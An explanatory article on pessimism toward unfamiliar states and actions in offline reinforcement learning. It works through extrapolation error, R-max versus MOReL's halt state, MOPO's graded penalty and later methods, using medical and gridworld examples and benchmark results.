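# Pessimism toward unfamiliar states in offline reinforcement learning

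## Why does learning from a fixed record go wrong in unfamiliar states?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions from the rewards that follow them. The agent usually learns by trial and error, adjusting its actions after observing their results. In offline reinforcement learning, it instead learns from a fixed dataset of past interactions, often produced by people or an older program. From this data it must learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, with no new interaction during training. This approach is appealing in medicine, driving and robotics, where a learner's mistakes can be expensive or deadly and large logs of past decisions already exist.

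Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms often do badly with a fixed dataset because they put high values on actions that the dataset hardly contains, and then choose those actions. The best-known remedies are pessimistic, treating actions as bad where data are scarce. This reverses an older principle for exploring agents, which treats the unknown as good. Optimism makes sense for exploring agents because they can try an action and correct their estimate if it was too high, whereas an agent limited to a fixed dataset can't collect the new data it would need to do this.

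### A hospital as a decision process

The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses medicine as one of its examples. The data are the treatment histories of real patients, and the actions are the ones their physicians chose. A half-trained program cannot be allowed to experiment on patients, so it may have only this record to learn from.

The standard mathematical description is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. In the hospital, a state might be a patient's vital signs and test results at noon, an action a drug and a dose, and the next state the same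 measurements at four o'clock. The reward might be 100 when a patient goes home well, −100 when a patient dies, and zero at every step between. (Real charts show only part of a patient's condition, so Levine and colleagues suggest a partially observed version of the model for medicine. The simpler one is enough to show the problem.)

A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: the agent multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ. The Q-value of a state-action pair, that is, of one action in one situation, is the expected total of discounted reward from taking that action and following a policy π afterwards:

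Q^π(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

Anyone who had the Q-values of the best policy would need nothing else. In each state, take the action with the highest one.

Many algorithms estimate these values with the Bellman backup, an update that sets the value of a pair to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. In Q-learning, the classic version, the next state is worth as much as its best action:

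Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Suppose a physician gives a drug at noon, the patient is stable at four, and the algorithm currently estimates the value of the best action at four as 80. With an immediate reward of 0 and γ = 0.99, it assigns the noon decision a value of 0 + 0.99 × 80 = 79.2. Computing one estimate from another in this way, without waiting to see whether the patient recovers, is called bootstrapping.

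An offline dataset is a list of such steps (s, a, r, s′). The behaviour policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced them. In the hospital, it is the doctors' habits. Coverage is how often the dataset contains the state-action pairs that a given policy would visit. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes the two settings by coverage. An exploring agent creates its own coverage, while an offline agent gets it from the behaviour policy and cannot improve it. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, makes the same point about the analyst, who has a log and cannot change the assignments that produced it.

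Yet a policy that only copied the doctors could do about as well as they did. To do better, it must sometimes choose differently, so the learner must answer what Levine and colleagues call counterfactual queries, questions about what would happen under courses of action that the dataset does not show.

### Why the errors do not average out

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this failure extrapolation error, in which the learner assigns an unrealistic value to a state-action pair it has not seen. A neural network returns a value for any input, including a dose that no physician ever gave. Fujimoto and colleagues list three causes. First, the data may be absent, so the estimate depends on how the network extrapolates from whatever similar cases exist. Second, the dataset's frequencies may differ from the true probabilities.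 If the only patient who got a drug recovered, the recorded recovery rate is 100 per cent. Third, training weights each pair by its frequency in the dataset, so a network can fit the doctors' usual choices well but poorly estimate the values of the choices the new policy prefers.

None of that makes the errors point upwards, and Fujimoto and colleagues note that they need not. The upward push comes from the max in the backup. Take a state with two untried drugs whose true value is 50 each, and suppose the estimate for each is off by 10, up or down with equal chance and independently. On average each estimate is right. But the larger of the two is 60 unless both came out low, so it is 60 three times in four, and its average is 55. With ten such drugs the largest is 60 in all but one case in 1,024. Maximising amounts to a search for the pairs with the luckiest errors, and the more untried options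 there are, the more surely it finds one. (Theorists have since split a policy's loss formally into its sources, and this selection effect is one of them.)

Bootstrapping then carries the error backwards. The overestimate at four o'clock becomes part of the target for noon, and the noon value part of the target for the morning. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, write the step as an inequality. Let ζₖ(s, a) be the distance between the estimate after k rounds and the true optimal value, and δₖ(s, a) the fresh error that round k adds. Then

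ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ · max over a′ of E[ ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′) ]

The inequality bounds the error at a state-action pair by its own fresh error plus the discounted worst error at the next step. If the fresh errors never exceed some δ, applying the inequality repeatedly bounds the error by δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ when γ = 0.99. Kumar and colleagues expect fresh errors to be high on pairs outside the dataset, because training never directly reduces them there. So a pair recorded thousands of times can end up with a bad value because a pair that was never recorded might follow it. In their example, an agent must get from the top-left corner of a small grid to the bottom-left, while the behaviour policy mostly walks to the bottom-right. Ordinary backups there spread large errors from the rarely visited pairs into the well-visited ones.

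An agent that can act corrects much of this overestimation as it learns. If it overvalues a drug, it tries the drug, sees the result and lowers its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues remark that overestimation may even help such an agent by sending it to collect data where its estimates are poor. An agent learning from a fixed dataset can't test its estimates this way, so the errors remain. Q-learning's convergence guarantee doesn't apply either. According to *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it assumes that the agent experiences every state-action pair infinitely often, which is impossible with a finite dataset.

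Fujimoto and colleagues ran three experiments on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains one network to estimate Q-values and another to pick actions with high estimated values. In the cleanest experiment, two DDPG agents learned side by side from the same stream of a million steps, but only one of them chose the actions. The other did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the acting agent's stayed stable. In the second experiment, the dataset came from an agent made deliberately noisy to give wide coverage, and the offline agent's estimates were still unstable. In the third, the data came from a trained expert. The offline agent soon drifted to non-expert actions that it overvalued and failed to learn at all, because an expert's record contains almost nothing about what happens when one does something else.

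Other groups have found the same pattern. Kumar and colleagues trained an agent on expert data for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and its Q-values were large and positive while its actual returns were negative. Enlarging the dataset did not close the gap, which suggests a cause other than ordinary overfitting. On Atari video games, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that existing algorithms trained on data from one behaviour policy performed worse than that policy. In a maze task, Jeen (2024) found in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that predicted values rose as the datasets got smaller and poorer, while returns stayed low.

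Learning from a fixed record does not always go wrong. Levine and colleagues point out that standard algorithms can do very well when the behaviour policy acts at random, because then no action is unfamiliar. They also cite a robot that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts, although further live practice improved it considerably. The danger arises when the data cover a narrow range of actions, as a hospital's log usually does because doctors do not prescribe at random.

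Algorithms that learn a model of the environment have the same problem. Such an algorithm fits transition probabilities and rewards to the record, then searches the model for the best plan. Where the model errs in some plan's favour, the search tends to find that plan. This is called model exploitation, and it can be severe, since Jeen describes learned simulators as potentially "pathologically incorrect" outside their training data. Q-learning on a fixed dataset behaves similarly, even though it doesn't build an explicit model. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning on such a dataset converges to the optimal values of a different MDP. In that MDP, the transition probabilities are the dataset's frequencies, and every state-action pair missing from the dataset ends the episode with a reward equal to the algorithm's initial value for that pair. The initial guess for an untried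 drug, which a few live trials would have corrected, therefore remains that drug's value permanently.

### Why optimism works for an agent that can go and look

An exploring agent's best initial guess about reward is a high one. Researchers had long used this as a rule of thumb before Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) justified it formally with the R-max algorithm. The agent keeps a complete model of its environment and marks every state-action pair as known or unknown. All pairs start as unknown. In the model, an unknown pair gives R_max, the highest possible reward, and leads to a fictitious state where every action gives R_max forever. The agent follows the best plan in this model and records the rewards and next states. Once a pair has enough observations, the agent marks it known, replaces the fictitious outcome with the observed frequencies, and plans again.

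The best plan in the model either keeps to known pairs or is likely to enter an unknown one. If it keeps to known pairs, the model is accurate about it, and since the model only ever overstates the alternatives, the plan is close to the best in reality too. If it enters an unknown pair, the agent collects an observation, and only a limited number of observations are needed before every pair is known. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) gives the same two cases for ordinary MDPs. Brafman and Tennenholtz gave theirs for two-player games, which include MDPs as the case where the opponent has a single move. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the agent comes within 2ε of the best average reward that policies settling down within T steps can achieve. The number of steps this takes is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, T, 1/ε and 1/δ.

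An optimistic agent can correct its mistakes only if it can return to the states where it made them. Brafman and Tennenholtz think their results are mainly of interest where every state is reachable from every other, because an agent can only learn what an action does in a state by visiting that state many times. The agent can't correct its optimism if one bad try is final, or if it learns from a fixed record and can't try anything. A pessimistic learner can still track which state-action pairs are unknown, but treat them as leading to a halt state with low reward instead of high reward.

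### Two drugs and one patient

The contrast appears even in a two-armed bandit. A bandit is an MDP with one state and one step, in which the agent picks one of several actions, or arms, and gets a reward. In this example the arms are two drugs, and the reward is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. Drug A works for 60 per cent of patients and drug B for 40 per cent. The record covers 1,000 patients given A and one given B.

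The greedy rule picks the drug with the higher observed recovery rate. For A that rate will be close to 0.6. For B it is 1 if the one patient recovers, which happens with probability 0.4, and 0 otherwise. So the greedy rule picks the worse drug 40 per cent of the time.

The alternative is to adjust each estimate for how little data stands behind it. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, use the penalty

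b(n) = √( log(2K/δ) / (2n) )

where n is the number of times the record contains the arm, K the number of arms and δ a chosen small probability of error. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of n draws is likely to stray from the true mean. With two arms and δ = 0.05 the logarithm is log 80, so the penalty is √(log(80)/(2n)), which makes about 0.047 for A and 1.48 for B. Subtracting it gives a lower confidence bound (LCB), and adding it gives an upper one.

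| | Drug A | Drug B, its patient recovered | Drug B, its patient did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the record | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Observed recovery rate | about 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty | 0.047 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| Upper bound | about 0.65 | 2.48 | 1.48 |
| Lower bound | about 0.55 | −0.48 | −1.48 |

A rule that goes by the upper bound picks B whether or not the one patient recovered, while a rule that goes by the lower bound always picks A. With only the record to go on, the optimistic, upper-bound rule does worst. It is certain to lose 0.2 recoveries per patient, while the greedy rule loses 0.08 on average and the lower-bound rule loses none.

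A hospital that applies the upper-bound rule to new patients, updating the bounds after each result, starts by giving them B, and B's uncertainty margin shrinks with each patient. If B's observed recovery rate settles near 0.4, its upper bound drops below A's after about 36 patients on B, with about seven fewer recoveries than A would have produced. A hospital that chose B from the fixed record and never revised the choice would lose 200 recoveries over the next 1,000 patients.

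The lower-bound rule does well in this example because A really is the better drug. If B cured 90 per cent of patients, the rule would still pick A and lose 0.3 recoveries per patient, and nobody could tell from the record. Pessimism can therefore make permanent mistakes too, but it gives the hospital a floor on performance by choosing a drug whose recovery rate is well estimated from 1,000 patients.

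The greedy rule can also fail on large records. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any record of 500 samples or more, there are bandit problems in which the behaviour policy picks the best arm more than nine times in ten and the greedy rule still loses, on average, close to 0.3 per decision, with rewards between 0 and 1. In their illustration, the best arm always pays 1/2 and the others pay 1 a quarter of the time. An arm that was tried once and happened to pay 1 therefore looks better than the best arm, and the greedy rule picks it. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) makes a related point about policies in general. Because of such overestimates, a naive method may need a dataset that is informative about the value of every policy before it can guarantee a near-optimal choice, and no hospital has such a dataset.

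### Unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states

"Unfamiliar" can describe an action or a state, and the two cause harm at different times. An unfamiliar action is one that the behaviour policy did not take in a state that the dataset contains, such as a dose that the hospital has never given for a common infection. An unfamiliar state is absent from the dataset, such as a patient with a combination of illnesses that the hospital has never treated.

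Unfamiliar actions corrupt training. In Q-learning, s and s′ both come from the record, so only the action a′ inside the max can be new. Levine and colleagues observe that, for algorithms of this kind, a shift in actions can make the targets badly wrong, while a shift in states has no effect on training. For this reason, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024; "OOD" means out-of-distribution) defines unfamiliar actions only for states inside the dataset. An action in an unfamiliar state never enters the update, so its value cannot corrupt any other.

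Mao and colleagues describe three ways an agent can reach unfamiliar states after deployment. It may take an unfamiliar action that leads somewhere new. It may, by chance, start in an unfamiliar state or get an unusual outcome from an ordinary action. Or something external, such as wind or a person getting in a robot's way, may push it off course. Training never shaped the agent's policy in these states, so its behaviour there is uncontrolled, and each odd step can take it further from the data.

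Mistakes can compound in unfamiliar states even if the learner never overvalues anything. Levine and colleagues show this with a result about imitation. Suppose a learner is given the correct action for every state in the dataset but still errs at a rate ε on states of that kind. Over H steps, the best general bound on its mistakes grows as H²ε, because one mistake can lead to states where it keeps making them. If the learner can also collect correct actions for the states its own policy visits, the bound grows only as Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of 1 per cent, ignoring constants, the second bound allows one mistake. The first allows 100, which guarantees nothing because there are only 100 steps.

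An algorithm that plans in a learned model can reach unfamiliar states during training, because it strings together simulated steps. The model's predictions are least reliable in those states, which makes the problem worse for an ordinary planner. A pessimistic planner, however, can give a low value to plans that lead there before anyone deploys them. If wind or chance puts the agent in such a state anyway, the penalty doesn't help it choose an action there.

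## How does a halt state keep a planner away from unknown states?

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) changes the model, not the planner, to prevent model exploitation. It adds a fictitious state, HALT, which has a low reward at every step and no way out, and reroutes every unknown state-action pair to it. An ordinary planner then avoids unknown pairs because they lead to a low return.

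### Building the pessimistic model

The algorithm, also called MOReL, starts by learning the dynamics. It fits a model P̂(s′ | s, a) to the recorded steps by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the recorded next states most probable. (The analysis takes the reward function as given, but an algorithm can learn that from the record too.)

It then divides all state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the learner can guarantee that

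D_TV( P̂(· | s, a), P(· | s, a) ) ≤ α

Here P is the true dynamics, α is a small tolerance, and D_TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the model gives a patient a 70 per cent chance of being stable at four o'clock and the true chance is 60 per cent, the distance is at least 0.1.

A state-action pair counts as unknown if the learner has no grounds for trusting the model's prediction, even if that prediction happens to be perfect. A known pair doesn't have to appear in the dataset. If the record contains many patients on 10 and 20 milligrams of a drug, a good model may predict the effect of 15 reliably. According to Kidambi and colleagues, the known set grows with more data close to the pair in question, and with a representation of states that supports more reliable generalisation, such as one based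 on physics.

With the pairs sorted, MOReL builds the pessimistic model:

- From a known pair, the next state follows P̂ and the reward is the usual one.
- From an unknown pair, the next state is HALT with probability 1.
- In HALT, every action leads back to HALT with a reward of −κ.

The theory sets κ to R_max, the largest absolute reward, so that HALT gives the worst possible reward forever. An unknown state-action pair keeps its immediate reward, and the penalty starts one step later.

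Finally, MOReL can use any planning algorithm to plan in the altered model. The analysis allows for a plan that falls short of the best one by some amount ε_π. The planner can optionally start from an imitation of the behaviour policy.

### The same exit under R-max and MOReL

Kidambi and colleagues took the split between known and unknown from exploration algorithms such as R-max and reversed its purpose. To see the reversal, suppose the discount is 0.9 and rewards lie between −1 and 1. An agent is in a room where staying earns 0.5 a step, for a discounted total of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. The room has one exit, which does not appear in the dataset and brings no immediate reward.

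R-max assumes that the exit leads to a state paying 1 forever. That state is worth 10, and the agent gets there one step later, so the exit is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the agent leaves. MOReL assumes a state paying −1 forever, which makes the exit worth −9, and the agent stays. (In the original algorithm of Brafman and Tennenholtz, the unknown pair itself also pays the maximum, which would make the exit worth 10.)

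Suppose the exit actually leads to a state that gives a reward of x at every step forever. Leaving is then worth 9x, which beats the 5 from staying if x is above about 0.56. If x is 1, the pessimistic agent gets 5 instead of 9 every time it starts in that room. If x is −1, it gets 14 more by staying than it would by leaving. An R-max agent leaves in both cases, so it gets 9 when x is 1 and −9 when x is −1.

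A halt state penalizes unknown state-action pairs but doesn't forbid them. If staying in the room earned −0.95 a step, it would be worth −9.5, and the pessimistic planner would take the unknown exit, which is worth −9.

The planner also accepts some risk of reaching unknown states. Suppose the room offers a second known action that earns 1 a step but has a chance p, at each step, of dropping the agent into a corridor where every action is unknown and brings no immediate reward. Being in the corridor is worth −9. The second action is then worth (1 − 8.1p)/(0.1 + 0.9p), which exceeds 5 as long as p is below about 4 per cent. At 3 per cent the planner prefers it, although the agent then has a 95 per cent chance of landing in the corridor within 100 steps. This happens because a discount factor of 0.9 gives very little weight to a disaster 30 steps away. HALT exists only in the model, so a real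 agent in the corridor goes on acting.

### How far the altered model can mislead

Planning in a deliberately false model makes sense only if a policy's value there says something about its value in reality. Theorem 1 of *MOReL* bounds the difference in both directions. Write J(π, M) for the expected return of policy π in the real environment and J(π, M̂ₚ) for its return in the pessimistic model. Then

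J(π, M̂ₚ) ≤ J(π, M) + A + B

J(π, M̂ₚ) ≥ J(π, M) − A − B − C

with

A = 2R_max/(1 − γ) · D_TV(ρ₀, ρ̂₀)

B = 2γR_max/(1 − γ)² · α

C = 2R_max/(1 − γ) · E[γᵀ]

The upper inequality guards against model exploitation because it limits how much the model can overvalue any policy, including the one the planner finds. The lower inequality limits how much the model can undervalue a policy.

Term A covers errors in the estimated distribution of starting states, where ρ₀ is the true distribution and ρ̂₀ is the one estimated from the data. The factor 2R_max/(1 − γ) is the difference between the best and worst possible returns, which is 200 when γ is 0.99 and R_max is 1.

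Term B covers errors on known pairs. At each step, the model may diverge from the real environment with probability at most α, and all later rewards may then differ, which is why 1 − γ appears squared. With the same numbers, B is 19,800α. A tolerance of 0.001 allows an error of nearly 20, and a tolerance of 0.01 allows 198, almost the whole range of possible returns. The guarantee is weak unless the model is extremely accurate on the pairs treated as known.

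Term C is the loss due to pessimism. T is the hitting time, the first step at which π reaches an unknown pair in the real environment, or infinity if it never does. If a policy reaches an unknown pair at step 10, C is 200 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 181. If it does so at step 500, C is about 1.3. C is an average over possible histories, so a policy that has a 1% chance of reaching an unknown pair at step 10, and otherwise never reaches one, has a C of about 1.8.

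C appears in only one of the inequalities because a halt state can lower a policy's value but never raise it. To prove this, Kidambi and colleagues run a policy in both the real environment and a copy that has the true dynamics plus HALT. The two runs are identical until the policy takes an unknown state-action pair. From then on, the reward at every step is −R_max in the copy and between −R_max and R_max in the real environment.

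Applying the theorem once to the learned policy and once to the optimal one shows that the learned policy falls short by at most ε_π + 2A + 2B + C, where C is now the term for the optimal policy. More data shrink A and B towards zero. C remains if the behaviour policy never goes where the optimal policy goes, because more data from the behaviour policy will not make those state-action pairs known. The model's accuracy in places that the optimal policy never visits makes no difference.

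The same argument also gives a guarantee relative to the behaviour policy. With enough recorded episodes, every pair that the behaviour policy visits becomes known, so that policy's C is zero. Kidambi and colleagues conclude that, with high probability, MOReL does at least as well as the behaviour policy, apart from the planner's error and a statistical error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of episodes. The statistical error can still be large if some transitions are very rare, because the bound divides by the smallest transition probability.

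### What no offline method can recover

Could a cleverer algorithm avoid term C? Kidambi and colleagues prove that in the worst case it could not do much better. They first restate C in terms of visits. If the optimal policy spends a share d of its discounted time on unknown pairs, C is at most 2R_max · d/(1 − γ)². Their Proposition 4 is the matching lower bound. For any discount of at least 0.95 and any share ε up to (1 − γ)/log(1/(1 − γ)), there is an environment and a behaviour policy such that the optimal policy spends at most ε of its time on pairs missing from the dataset, and every policy learned from that dataset alone loses at least

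R_max/(4(1 − γ)²) · ε/log(1/(1 − γ))

The proof uses an environment that works like a combination lock, a chain of states with three actions in each and a reward only in the last. The optimal policy takes the same action in every state and goes straight to the end. The dataset contains only three state-action pairs: a step forward from the first state, a step back from the second, and the rewarded action in the last. An agent that starts at the beginning has to guess what to do in the states between the second and the last. With γ = 0.99, the chain has about 47 states, and any policy learned from the dataset needs at least 10,000 steps on average to reach the end. By then, discounting has reduced the reward to almost nothing.

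The two bounds have the same form, but at γ = 0.99 the upper bound is about 37 times the lower one, and this factor grows with the logarithm of 1/(1 − γ). Because of this gap, Kidambi and colleagues call MOReL minimax optimal only up to log factors. The result concerns the hardest environments, so it doesn't show how much a halt state reduces performance in ordinary ones.

### The detector that ran in the experiments

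The theory needs a detector that can guarantee the model's accuracy on a pair, which nobody can do for a neural network in an environment with unknown dynamics. The program uses disagreement as a substitute. It trains four networks on the same record, each from different random starting weights and with the data in a different order. Each network predicts the next state. The program then takes the largest distance between any two of the four predictions:

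disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖ fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a) ‖

A state-action pair counts as unknown if the networks' predictions for it differ by more than a threshold. Networks trained on plenty of data for a pair should make the same prediction, while networks trained without such data should guess differently.

Kidambi and colleagues compute the disagreement on every recorded pair and set the threshold at the average plus β standard deviations. They try values of β from 0 up to the value that puts the threshold at the largest disagreement in the dataset. At β = 0, recorded pairs with above-average disagreement count as unknown, so the planner may avoid actions that appear in the data. When a simulated episode reaches an unknown pair, it ends with a single large negative reward, equal to the lowest reward in the dataset minus an offset between 30 and 200. Kidambi and colleagues chose these settings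 by running policies in the real simulator, which a hospital with only a log could not do.

This detector differs greatly from the theoretical one. Four networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data, can make similar extrapolation errors, leaving little disagreement between their predictions. No formula converts the disagreement threshold into a value of α, so Theorem 1 doesn't strictly apply to the program that produced the results.

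Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well disagreement among the networks signals prediction error on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They started a learned model at recorded states, fed its own predictions back into it, and compared the results with what really happened. Over ten steps, the prediction error rose from about 0.03 to 0.14, while disagreement barely changed. The correlation between the two was 0.31.

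Their own signal, which measures how far the last few steps as a group lie from similar stretches in the record, reached 0.94. They argue that a simulated episode can go wrong through a series of steps that each look plausible, and that a detector judging one pair at a time will miss this. The test covers one dataset, and it measures disagreement by the standard deviation across the networks, whereas MOReL uses the largest distance between any two of them. Still, the result supports the concern behind term B, that small errors on known pairs build up over an episode.

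### What MOReL achieved in 2020

Kidambi and colleagues used four simulated robots: Hopper, HalfCheetah, the two-legged Walker2d and the four-legged Ant. They collected five datasets of a million steps each for every robot. One dataset came from a partly trained policy alone, and the other four mixed that policy with noisy and random behaviour. They averaged results over five random seeds for each of the 20 environment-dataset pairs.

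MOReL had the highest average return on 12 of the 20 datasets, against 5 for the next best algorithm. It came first on all ten Ant and Hopper datasets and two of the five for Walker2d, but lost narrowly on all five for HalfCheetah. The figures for the competing algorithms came from an earlier paper and had no error bars. MOReL also received an extra input, the velocity of the robot's centre of mass, so the comparison was not perfectly even.

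The most informative experiment removed the halt state. A planner working in the unaltered model did surprisingly well at first, about as well as established offline methods that use no model. After a few hundred rounds of policy improvement, though, its returns on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d could fall quickly. Kidambi and colleagues read this as the planner over-exploiting the model's errors. With the halt state, returns rose almost steadily and stayed up. The policy's value in the pessimistic model also followed its real return closely and never exceeded it by much, as Theorem 1 predicts, even though the theorem's conditions did not hold exactly. (Whether penalties of this kind work for the reason their designers give is a separate matter, which later experiments have examined.)

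The halt state could not make up for poor data. Another comparison used data from either an untrained policy that acted at random or the partly trained policy.

| Robot | Return of the partly trained policy itself | MOReL on data from that policy | MOReL on random data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,202 | 3,642 | 2,354 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,206 | 6,028 | 2,698 |
| Walker2d | 1,439 | 3,709 | 1,290 |
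| Ant | 1,241 | 3,663 | 1,001 |

MOReL did much better than the policy that produced its data, tripling the return on Hopper. It did worse with random data on every robot, although random behaviour tries a wider variety of actions. A random policy falls over early, so its data contain few examples of successful running. This is term C in practice, because the best policy soon leaves the region the data cover.

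### A slope instead of a cliff

A halt state draws a sharp line. Just inside the threshold a pair costs nothing extra, and just outside it the pair costs everything. In work done at the same time as MOReL, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replaced the line with a penalty that grows with the estimated error of the model:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

The planner maximises r̃ in the learned model, with no halt state. The term u(s, a) is an upper bound on the distance between the predicted and true next states, and λ converts that distance into reward.

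The justification rests on an exact identity. The difference between a policy's return in the model and in reality equals the discounted sum, along the model's trajectories, of the error in the value of the next state. If each step's reward drops by at least the error at that step, the total is a lower bound on the real return. Yu and colleagues prove that the policy π̂ that results satisfies

J(π̂, M) ≥ J(π, M) − 2λ · ε_u(π) for every policy π

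where ε_u(π) is the total discounted error estimate that π collects in the model. Taking π to be the behaviour policy, whose ε_u should be small, shows that the learned policy should do about as well or better. Taking π to be a bolder policy shows the trade-off. It may earn more, but the guarantee weakens in proportion to the model error along its path.

We can compare the two designs in the room with the exit. Suppose the model predicts that the exit leads to a known state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, so the exit is worth 9 without pessimism. If distance is measured in total variation, from 0 to 1, λ should in theory be 2γR_max/(1 − γ), which is 18 here. Yu and colleagues write half that because their distance runs from 0 to 2. Suppose also that MOReL uses a tolerance α of 0.1.

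| Bound on the model's error at the exit | Worth of the exit with a halt state | Worth of the exit with a graded penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 7.2 |
| 0.2 | −9 | 5.4 |
| 0.3 | −9 | 3.6 |
| 1 | −9 | −9 |

Staying has a value of 5. The two designs lead to the same choice when the model is certainly right and when it may be quite wrong. They differ when the error bound is 0.2, where the graded penalty lets the agent leave and the halt state makes it stay. Leaving is the better choice there, because even in the worst case that bound allows, it has a higher value than staying. Yu and colleagues similarly note that under a soft penalty an agent can take a few risky steps and return to familiar states, and is penalized only for those steps, whereas a halt state cuts off everything beyond the first unknown state-action pair.

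A halt state only needs the error estimate to fall on the correct side of the threshold, whereas a graded penalty needs the estimate to be accurate everywhere, including far from the data, where it is least trustworthy.

In practice Yu and colleagues had no true bound either. Their networks predict both the next state and how noisy it will be, and u is the largest noise level that any network in the ensemble predicts. They acknowledge that this has no theoretical guarantee. It is also an odd measure of unfamiliarity, because a well-recorded treatment with variable results would get a high penalty, while an untried one would get a low penalty if all the networks happened to predict a steady outcome. They also set λ by hand.

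Even so, MOPO reached states that the data didn't cover. In one test, the data showed HalfCheetah running, and Yu and colleagues changed the rewards to favor jumping. MOPO's average return was 4,017, while the best episode in the data scored 1,809 under the new rewards. The same algorithm without the penalty averaged 2,971, and its results varied very widely between runs. In the other test, the Ant had to run at 30 degrees to its recorded direction. MOPO scored 2,531 and the version without the penalty scored 14, which is strong evidence that the penalty mattered there.

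On D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, MOPO was weaker when the data came from a single half-trained policy. On the Hopper version of this data, it scored 28 and a model-free method scored 48, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. Yu and colleagues suspect that the actions in such data vary too little to train a model that generalises.

Kidambi and colleagues later compared MOReL and MOPO on 12 of these datasets, where MOReL averaged 64 and MOPO 37. However, a table from 2026 lists MOPO at 70 on tasks with the same names, so the original gap probably reflected tuning and implementation at least as much as the difference between MOReL's halt state and MOPO's graded penalty.

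### Stopping rules in more recent work

Both designs depend on an estimate of the model's uncertainty, and several later methods tried to avoid this. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2023) describes two of them. COMBO lowers the Q-values of state-action pairs that the model generates, relative to those of pairs in the data. RAMBO trains the model against the policy, adjusting the model's predictions so that the policy performs badly in it while the model still fits the data.

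The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the 2020 designs, MOPO's penalty and MOReL's pessimistic model, as the main approaches. However, it describes the penalty as ensemble disagreement, which is MOReL's signal, not MOPO's. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies the graded penalty to physical robots, combining it with a widely used method for training policies.

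Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine a halt with a graded penalty. Their model is a network that assigns a number, the energy, to any proposed step (s, a, s′). Training lowers the energy of recorded steps and raises the energy of false ones, whose next states are slightly distorted copies of real ones. This makes the energy rise steeply just outside the data. To predict, the program searches for a next state with low energy. If even the best candidate has an energy above a threshold, the program treats the state-action pair (s, a) as unfamiliar and ends the simulated episode. For the remaining pairs, it subtracts a penalty that grows with how much several such models disagree about the Q-value of the next state. Disagreement about details of the next state that don't affect its value therefore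 adds no penalty.

The reasoning is that the penalty should apply only near the data, because disagreement is a fair measure of error there but is meaningless farther away. On one HalfCheetah dataset, the energy had a correlation of 0.79 with the true prediction error. Fang and colleagues then removed each safeguard in turn.

| Robot (data from a half-trained policy) | Both safeguards | Penalty only | Stopping rule only |
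|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 107.0 | 93.5 | 69.3 |
| Walker2d | 92.7 | 89.5 | 66.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 76.9 | 73.6 | 54.9 |

Removing the slope hurt performance far more than removing the cliff. This may be partly because the simulated episodes lasted at most five steps from a recorded state, which left little time to stray. Over 12 D4RL datasets, the full method, which combines the two, averaged 80.8, slightly above the best earlier method's 80.0.

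MOReL sends an unknown state-action pair to a state with a very low reward, while Fang and colleagues end the episode with a value of zero. Zero is pessimistic only if rewards are mostly positive. If staying in a room gave a reward of −0.5 per step, a planner would head for an unknown pair to end the episode. Their guarantee is also looser than MOReL's, because it counts the full probability that the optimal policy ever enters unfamiliar territory, without discounting for how late it does so. With γ = 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, certain entry at step 500 adds 200 to their bound, compared with about 1.3 in MOReL's.

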